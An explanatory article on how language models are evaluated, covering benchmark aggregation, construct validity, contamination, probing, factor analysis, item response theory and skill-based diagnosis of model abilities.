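# Testing Language Models for Specific Abilities: What Probing Datasets Show That Benchmark Scores Do Not

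## What a benchmark score leaves out

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. It can write an answer to a question, a summary or a piece of software by adding one piece after another. Researchers and companies compare language models mostly using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the set as a shared framework for comparing models. The usual result is an aggregate score, which averages the results over all items or over several benchmarks. Tests of specific abilities are instead meant to identify which properties of a model produce its right and wrong answers, and so to predict where it will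 make mistakes next.

A benchmark score also depends on how the results are averaged. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, covers 57 subjects. According to Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, the correct calculation averages over all the questions, and averaging the 57 subject scores instead gives a result that differs by several percentage points.

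### How a model gets its score

The evaluator can let the model write an answer and compare it with a reference answer. This works well when the answer is a number or a letter. Free text is harder because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the evaluator is testing. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of the field. Benchmark designers work around it by offering a fixed set of options, running the model's code against tests, or paying people (or using another model) to grade the answers.

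The other method needs no writing at all. The evaluator gives the model the question, appends each candidate answer in turn, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to that answer's text. For an answer *a* made of several pieces *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, following a question *x*, the logarithms add up:

log P(*a* | *x*) = log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + log P(*a*₃ | *x*, *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

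The candidate answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Each additional piece lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide the total by the answer's length. The method requires access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, therefore uses probabilities for models with public weights and written answers for the rest.

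A benchmark score also depends on the form of the question. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the evaluator scores the letters. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for Mistral-7B in the cloze form and 72.4% in the multiple-choice form. Falcon-7B, a model of similar size, fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options gives. The gap between the two models was therefore 9.9 points in the cloze form and 46.5 in the multiple-choice form, on the same questions. Falcon-7B's cloze score suggests that it had learned some of the science and that the lettered format caused its low multiple-choice score.

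The choice of question form, metric and averaging method can largely reverse a ranking of models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian models that differ only in their training text, using two plausible combinations of these choices. The two rankings were largely reversed (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is complete reversal), and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other. A developer using these rankings to pick a training corpus would have picked a different one depending on the setup.

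### Two models with the same score

Suppose that evaluators have settled all this, and that a benchmark consists of 50 arithmetic items and 50 reading items.

| | Arithmetic (50 items) | Reading (50 items) | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 right | 25 right | 70% |
| Model B | 25 right | 45 right | 70% |

Model A is the better choice for checking invoices and model B for searching long reports, but the aggregate score gives no reason to prefer one to the other for either task.

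The 70% also depends on the designer's mix of items. With 80 arithmetic and 20 reading items, and the same rates of success, model A would score 82% and model B 58%. If the mix were reversed, model B would lead by the same margin, though neither model had changed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that an aggregate score depends on both the benchmark and the system. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, a set of mathematics competition problems. This average does not give an informed estimate of the model's chance of solving any one problem, even if the problem is known to be very easy or very hard.

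Reporting the two halves separately helps, but the sub-scores also need careful interpretation. If each reading item offers two options, model A's 25 out of 50 is what random guessing would get on average. Scores on so few items are also noisy. A model with a true success rate of 50% will score between about 36% and 64% on 50 items in 95% of tests. Few benchmark papers allow for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Finally, the designer chose the label "reading", and it may not describe everything the items test. If half of them ask how many years passed between two events in a story, the reading score also depends on subtraction.

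### Performance and ability

Performance is a fact about a model and a set of items together, such as model A getting 45 of these 50 items right. An ability is a property of the model, which somebody infers from performance and expects to hold for new items. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe this inference as a measurement plus a set of assumptions that together imply a conclusion. They also state which assumptions are sufficient for the most modest conclusion, a prediction of the model's average result on further items from the same source: the test items played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

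Under those conditions, model A's 90% is a fair estimate of its accuracy on more arithmetic items of the same kind. If all the items were additions of two-digit numbers, the estimate applies only to such additions. The claim that model A can do arithmetic also covers long division and fractions, so a larger sample of additions would not support it. Some methods use a formula to infer abilities from answers. Item response theory, for example, estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

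Failures should be interpreted with the same caution. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child taking a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can be wrong about the world. She may fail because the question's wording confuses her. A language model may likewise fail to answer in the required format even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. Results depend so heavily on the prompt and the particular examples that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given task.

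### Right answers for the wrong reason

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is a property, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) explains that the matter is pressing for language models because people who read that a model "reasons" understand the word as they would for a person, and expect the model to have related abilities too.

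BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, shows how a test can fail to measure what it was built for. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was more similar to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A company that reports high BBQ accuracy may therefore be reporting that its model reasons well. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agree poorly with each other, so the other bias benchmarks are not a reliable standard for judging BBQ. Still, the comparison makes BBQ accuracy alone a doubtful measure of bias, and recent commercial releases often report no other bias benchmark.

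A shortcut is a surface cue that gives the right answer without the ability under test. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question about recycling with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question can still pick the soda can because it is the only drink. The model might instead infer from the options that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* treats this as much less of a problem, because the model then answers the intended question. Shortcuts of some kind are common. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on answer options alone scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the images or the questions. Guessing among the ten options for each question would score about 10%.

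Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a blatant case. The researchers gave four public base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a benchmark item to answer and let them keep writing afterward. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with the official solutions and a typing error from the original. Across the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The corrected average is rough because it counts as wrong some items the model could have solved anyway, and because the matching rule requires exact wording and so misses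 paraphrased copies.

### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers who want to know more than a benchmark score shows often say that they "probe" a model, but they use the word in at least two senses. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them. In one of them, behavioural probing, the evaluator observes what the model does on carefully chosen items. For example, the evaluator might check whether the model gives "goes" a higher probability than "go" in the sentence "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "keys", would wrongly prefer "go". A probing dataset is a collection of such items, built so that success depends as far as possible on one chosen ability.

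In diagnostic probing, researchers run sentences through the model, record the numbers its layers compute, and train a second, small model, called a probing classifier, to predict a property of the sentence from those numbers, such as whether the subject is singular. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) uses "probing dataset" for the labelled examples that train and test the classifier, so the phrase has two different meanings in the literature.

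A successful classifier shows that the information can be extracted from the model, but not whether the model uses it. In a behavioural test, the model itself produces the correct answers, but *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that such success generally does not warrant strong conclusions about how the model represents the information. Lasri and colleagues add a third approach, causal probing, in which researchers alter the model's internal numbers and check whether its behaviour changes.

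### What a good ability test needs

A good test starts with an ability defined precisely enough that a second person could decide which items test it. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012, was meant to test everyday knowledge of the world by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", the word "it" refers to the suitcase, but replacing "small" with "large" makes it refer to the trophy. By 2020, language models scored above 90% on the challenge. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) uses this case to show what can go wrong.

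The items have to isolate the ability, leaving no other way to reach the answer. The challenge's designers warned against sentences such as one in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, where the association between "racecar" and "fast" is enough to answer correctly. More than 10% of the original items still turned out to have solutions of this kind. The items also went online, where later models could train on them.

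Test designers can't anticipate every way a model might answer correctly without the ability being tested, so a test needs control items that resemble the real ones but can't be solved using that ability. Elazar and colleagues made some by removing the two candidate nouns, or the whole first half, from Winograd sentences. The remaining text ("because it's too small") gives no basis for choosing between trophy and suitcase, yet models still chose correctly more often than chance. Ivanova concludes that the high scores reflected flaws in the test rather than deep knowledge of the world. However, the controls show only that associations account for some of the models' success, and they don't measure how much.

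Scores also need a chance baseline. A common correction, one of those Qian and colleagues compare, is (*y* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *y* is the score and *b* is the score expected from guessing, with negative results set to zero. A score of 60% becomes 0.20 when each item has two options and 0.56 when each has ten. If control items reveal a shortcut, the score on those items is a better value for *b*.

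Finally, the conclusion should be no broader than the test items justify. In the last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, after gathering evidence for and against each assumption, the researcher limits the conclusion to what that evidence supports. For the Winograd sentences, the conclusion would cover only pronouns in short English sentences with a certain structure. A broader conclusion requires more tests. Ivanova notes that success on 20 reasoning tasks that vary in content and format makes an ability to reason far more plausible than success on one.

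### From single tasks to leaderboards and back

Benchmarking in its present form goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, was tired of grand promises and began to fund work on concrete problems with public training data and unseen test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the line from there to benchmarks such as MNIST, where a program reads handwritten digits and accuracy alone describes its performance almost completely (the best methods now reach about 99.87%). Language models that could do many tasks needed broader benchmarks, and GLUE combined a range of tasks on one leaderboard. *PhysicsBench* (2026) recounts that models passed GLUE's non-expert human baseline within a year, which prompted a harder successor, SuperGLUE. HELM later widened the coverage further. Researchers also developed targeted tests during the leaderboard era, from the verb-agreement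 items of Linzen and colleagues in 2016 to CheckList in 2020, which uses sentence templates to test one ability at a time.

Aggregate scores are still useful. They are easy to compute, and developers can track them throughout training to see whether a model is still improving. They can also be more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how well each one performs. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models kept their order even though their accuracy figures changed. *Position* (2025), which otherwise opposes testing AI systems with exams made for people, accepts this as a real strength if the models trained on the same data, but competing language models seldom do. Scores that combine many benchmarks can also chart progress over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to estimate how fast algorithms improve,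 which doesn't require knowing what a capability score of 3 means in practice.

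## Statistical analysis of existing scores

Leaderboards and company reports already contain thousands of benchmark scores, which researchers can analyze for evidence of abilities without running new tests. They arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and check which columns correlate. If the models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on another, a shared ability may explain both results. If the same models also do well on a reading benchmark, that ability may be broader than mathematics.

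Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and computed the rank correlation of each pair (1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated). The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A coding benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to a model's rank in mathematics as a second mathematics benchmark. The individual correlations are rough because Epoch AI included any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common.

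### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis condenses such a grid into a few numbers per model. The analyst usually rescales the columns first so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. There can be as many components as benchmarks, but if the first one or two account for most of the variance (the total spread in the grid), the others add little.

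In the simplest case, *K* benchmarks all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, and the first component's share of the variance is

share = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*

If five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.71, the first principal component explains 0.71 + 0.29/5, or 77%, of the variance. With four uncorrelated benchmarks, it still explains 25%, so the same percentage means less in a study of four benchmarks than in a study of forty. Analysts guard against this with parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on random data of the same shape and keep only the components that explain more variance than the random ones.

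In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model's value on it is close to a plain average of its scores. The second component, barely larger than expected by chance, gave positive weight to agentic benchmarks, where a model operates a computer or works through a long task. It gave negative weight to some vision tests and to the hardest problems of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude; the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise. Epoch AI filled the many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which can strengthen whatever pattern already dominates.

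### Evidence for one general factor

Component analysis only summarises scores, whereas factor analysis also hypothesises that a few hidden variables, called factors, produce them, together with a remainder specific to each test. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. Psychologists developed the method to study human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

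Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the method to a public leaderboard. They began with 3,862 models and removed those that looked like variants of one another, leaving 591. The correlations among the 12 tests were all positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

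Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four abilities (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge) beneath the general factor, but when they fitted this structure, some of the estimated variances were negative, which is impossible. They then explored the data and settled on the general factor and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge together. Because they chose this version after seeing the data, it needs confirmation on other language models.

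The comparison with people also favours the models because models do not tire, so researchers can give them very long tests. Longer tests produce less noisy scores and therefore higher correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 items or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure. The narrow range of their tests is harder to correct for. All were verbal or mathematical, and none covered spatial ability, which broad human test batteries include. A narrower set of tests will produce a stronger general factor.

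### Evidence for several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had earlier come to the opposite conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. They called these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of ordinary text). Their most persuasive evidence concerns instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50), which a single ability can't explain.

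Still, 29 models are very few for estimating 27 sets of loadings, and the three-factor model fitted poorly. It scored 0.70 on one standard index of fit, below the minimum of 0.95 that Ilić and Gignac required. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks. The factors also correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a general factor could exist alongside them.

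In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures using results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The structures included a single factor, six unrelated factors (one for each benchmark) and a "bifactor" structure, in which each item depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The researchers preferred the bifactor structure, which fitted the correlations well and was good at predicting answers held back from the analysis. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The factor specific to IFEval, which tests whether models obey explicit instructions about their output, hardly depended on size but rose strongly with instruction tuning.

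Even a weak departure from one dimension can matter to someone choosing a model. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, after correcting for differences such as who had submitted each model, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The more flexible structures could also fit well even after the researchers had assigned items to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark labels were an incomplete guide to what the items had in common.

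Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 80% among those from the following six months. It fell to 64% among later models, which include the first ones trained to reason at length before answering, but this group has only four models, too few for parallel analysis. A firmer comparison adds a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and has seven models in each of the first two periods. The share fell from 92% to 77% between them, though parallel analysis still retained only one component in both periods.

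Krakauer also subtracted the first component and correlated what remained. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond then correlated at 0.59, school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, and school arithmetic and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, with progress in one ability coming at the expense of another, but they are partly a product of the arithmetic. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five numbers that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The two pairs that remain positively correlated are more interesting, though the correlation between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in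 the second.

### Item response theory

Most of these analyses use one score per benchmark. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for examinations, works with the individual answers. Its usual formula gives the probability that a certain model answers a certain item correctly:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply it separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%.

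Suppose an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5. For a model with ability 2, *a*(θ − *b*) = 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5, so the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. For a model with ability 0, it is 18%. If the discrimination were only 0.3, perhaps because the question is ambiguous, the probabilities would be 57% and 43%, and a right answer would be only weak evidence of which model gave it. For multiple-choice items, testers often add a minimum probability to allow for guessing.

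Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and discriminations beforehand, so a program estimates them together by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Unlike a plain average, the ability estimate depends on which items a model got right. The estimates also identify useless items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that an item that every model passes or every model fails provides no information about their differences. The same analysis can flag a model that fails easy items while passing much harder ones, even if its total score is ordinary. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses items to suit each model's level, since a question that is too hard for a weak model may be informative about a strong one.

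Item response theory needs many test-takers, and AI researchers have far fewer than examination boards do. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks, so that they could check the estimates against known true abilities. Classical estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle large benchmarks, but could get rankings and item properties wrong when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread, for instance in clusters.

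### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same formula can place whole benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses a benchmark score in place of the probability of a right answer, with θ as the model's capability and *b* as the benchmark's difficulty. This lets Epoch AI compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Any benchmark that two models share links them directly. If they share none, a third model tested on some of each one's benchmarks can link them. The original analysis covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

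*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single number to describe a model's capability for simplicity, while acknowledging that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. The approximation is often good. The capability estimate accounted for a median of 62% of the variance in scores on individual benchmarks, and an average of 81% on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also accounted for 85% of the variance in models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The exceptions resemble the Claudiness component. Some Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

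### Several abilities in one formula

To allow for two abilities, the analyst gives each item two weights:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*)))

Here θ₁ might be arithmetic and θ₂ reading, *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how much the item depends on each, and *d* sets the overall difficulty. Suppose a word problem has weights of 1.5 for arithmetic and 0.5 for reading, with *d* = 1. A language model with abilities 2 and 0 has an 88% probability of answering correctly (the sum is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2), and one with abilities 0 and 2 has a 50% probability. A statistical model with only one ability could give both the same θ and predict the same result. The formula also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other, which is doubtful if a language model can't begin the item without reading it correctly.

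It is also hard to say what the dimensions are. An analyst could replace "arithmetic" and "reading" with their sum and their difference, adjust the weights accordingly, and get the same predictions. The analyst therefore can't choose between these descriptions from the answers alone and needs an additional rule. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, finds that four dimensions suit its benchmark scores, and ties each one to a chosen benchmark so that it has a clear interpretation. The names of the four abilities therefore depend partly on which benchmarks the researchers chose.

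### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, uses item response theory with several abilities to study what existing benchmarks measure. It analyzes the answers of 100 models with public weights to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to measure general reasoning and ten meant to measure safety. Although the input did not include which group each benchmark belonged to, the analysis produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. The same two dimensions appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

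They then correlated each benchmark's scores with the models' estimated values on the two dimensions. Five of the 16 benchmarks illustrate the range of results:

| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
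| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary, so the −0.90 for HarmBench indicates a close link with safety. BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, is strongly linked to reasoning and has almost no link to safety. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model must track who did what before any age prejudice can show. WMDP counts ignorance of dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security as success, so models that reason well tend to score badly on it.

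Other evidence supports BenchMIRT's finding about BBQ. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues used a different method on 29 mostly older models and found that BBQ loaded almost entirely on their reasoning factor. Desai and colleagues' comparison of rankings also supported the finding. A low BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model is prejudiced, unless the evaluator also knows that the model can follow the questions.

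BenchMIRT also separates groups of questions within a benchmark. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for excessive refusal, and the harmless ones were more closely associated with reasoning than with safety. In HarmBench, requests to write phishing emails were associated with safety, but requests to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics were much less so. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a separate audit of HarmBench using different models, confirms that one dimension is too few for that benchmark but does not identify what the extra dimensions represent. Statistical evidence that a benchmark measures several things can thus be much stronger than the evidence for what those things are.

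Ai2 tested BenchMIRT by hiding some of the answers and having it predict whether they were right. It was correct 79% of the time. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall, was correct 70% of the time. The simpler method ignores differences in question difficulty. A one-ability model would also account for those differences, so the nine-point gain does not show how much the second dimension contributed.

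The practical benefit is shorter tests, because the most informative 10% of the questions gave Ai2 nearly the same ranking of the models on each dimension. Knowing which questions are most informative would also help somebody remove those most likely to expose an unsafe model. None of the models dates from after March 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Ai2 also warns that the two dimensions reflect the selection of benchmarks. Ten of the 16 were safety benchmarks, which made a safety dimension likely, and another selection might produce different dimensions.

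### Choosing the skills beforehand

Some researchers avoid the problem of naming dimensions by fixing a list of skills first. They link items to skills in a table known as a Q-matrix, which contains a 1 where an item requires a skill and a 0 where it does not. A small one might look like this:

| Item | Subtraction | Reading | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 − 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Years between two events in a story | 1 | 1 | 0 |
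| Area of a garden, described in words, without its pond | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A statistical model called a cognitive diagnosis model then uses the answers to estimate each test-taker's level in each skill. If a language model solves the first item and similar ones but fails the second kind, its estimated reading level falls, while its estimated subtraction level changes little. The related ADeLe battery rates how much of each ability an item demands. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) mentions ADeLe for its interpretable ability profiles.

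*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built a large Q-matrix automatically. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 items from five benchmarks, and grouped the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. Three engineers checked a sample of 780 links between items and skills, and at least two of the three accepted 83.6% of the links. *SKILLEVAL* then estimated skill profiles for 3,811 models. Across runs from different random starting points, the skill estimates correlated at 0.96 on average. For IRTNet, a rival method that learns its own dimensions, the correlation was about zero, and between 0.10 and 0.43 after the results were rotated into the best possible alignment.

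Stable profiles do not necessarily predict answers better. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). On items that other models' answers had helped to calibrate, ordinary item response theory with one ability reached 0.86, and SKILLEVAL, with its 100 skills, reached 0.82. These scores do not isolate the effect of the number of abilities, because the one-ability method estimated each item's difficulty separately, while SKILLEVAL inferred it from the question's text. SKILLEVAL can therefore predict answers to entirely new items, which the one-ability method cannot. On these items, SKILLEVAL reached 0.72 and IRTNet 0.75, but SKILLEVAL was better at predicting the models' scores on each of the five benchmarks.

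Arda and colleagues found better evidence that the models have different strengths when they used the profiles to send each question to a suitable model. Accuracy was 3.7 points higher than when always using the strongest model, at 37% of the cost. If models differed in only one ability, the strongest would have the best chance on every item, and no way of distributing the questions could be expected to beat it. The result does not establish that the 100 skills are the right ones, because models might also differ in how well they handle each benchmark's format.

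*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 35 mathematical abilities, some of which are areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and others processes, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model proposed the abilities and linked them to test items. Experts then revised the whole list and checked a tenth of the links. Across 41 models and three benchmarks, the method predicted whether models would answer unseen items correctly with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 from one benchmark to another.

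Zhang and colleagues also compared the ability estimates across benchmarks. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in all three benchmarks, and for 14 of these the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten items were unreliable, which limits how many abilities a useful list can include. The agreement is encouraging, but a general factor could produce it alone, because a model that is better at everything would get high estimates for all 19 abilities on all three benchmarks. A stricter test would be whether the algebra estimate from one benchmark predicts algebra performance on another better than it predicts geometry performance there.

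### Dependence on the models and benchmarks

Every method in this section relies on differences between models. If all the models in a study can read plain English, these methods can't detect that ability, even though nearly every item requires it, because it explains none of the differences in scores. They also can't detect an ability that all the models lack, because a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with any other test. Old benchmarks contribute little to the analysis for a similar reason once the leading models all score close to 100%. The number of factors is therefore the number of ways in which a particular group of models differs, and the models may share any number of other abilities.

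The choice of models also affects the size of the general factor. If the models range from GPT-2 to a recent one, scores on almost any two benchmarks will be highly correlated, because the older models do worse on both. Krakauer removed this effect by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share of the variance on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still retained it. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

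Researchers disagree more about model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. On Open LLM Leaderboard data, this model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. Hardy and colleagues, using data from the same leaderboard, interpret the size-related factor as a general ability that larger models have more of. The two positions differ mainly on how to treat size as a cause of ability. If size makes models better at everything, removing its effect also removes much of the general ability. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so a linear relationship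 with size accounts for less than a third of the factor's variation.

Leaderboards can also contain many near-copies, because anyone can adjust a public model slightly and submit it. Thousands of entries may descend from a few originals. An analysis that treats them as independent will look more precise than it is, and the peculiarities of one popular family may appear as a factor. Ilić and Gignac removed variants more and less strictly and obtained similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so copies alone are unlikely to have produced their general factor.

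Adding one benchmark can also change the results of a factor analysis. On Krakauer's four benchmarks, the weights of the first component barely changed as new models were added, and no model turned the component's direction by more than 0.57 degrees. With GPQA Diamond included, most new models turned it by 1 to 3 degrees, and DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. A factor analysis is best read as a description of a stated set of models and benchmarks. We should be more confident in a factor when it reappears in a different set, as the link between BBQ and reasoning has.

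### One ability or many?

There is good evidence for a large general factor in current scores, but this doesn't establish its cause. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

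Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to one general capacity. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that overlap between the tests could produce them. In a simple version of Thomson's idea, there are 1,000 small, independent skills and no general ability, and each test draws on a random 700 of the skills. Two tests then share about 490 skills, and their scores correlate at about 490/700, or 0.7, which produces a general factor. Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks of different categories is close to this, at 0.68.

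Epoch AI regards the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training material are stronger evidence, though such training might also improve performance on other tasks. A direct test would check whether scores on a new benchmark of an unusual ability follow the general factor, but this is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. The answer matters for forecasts because, in the contingent world, progress on each ability continues only as long as somebody pays for it.

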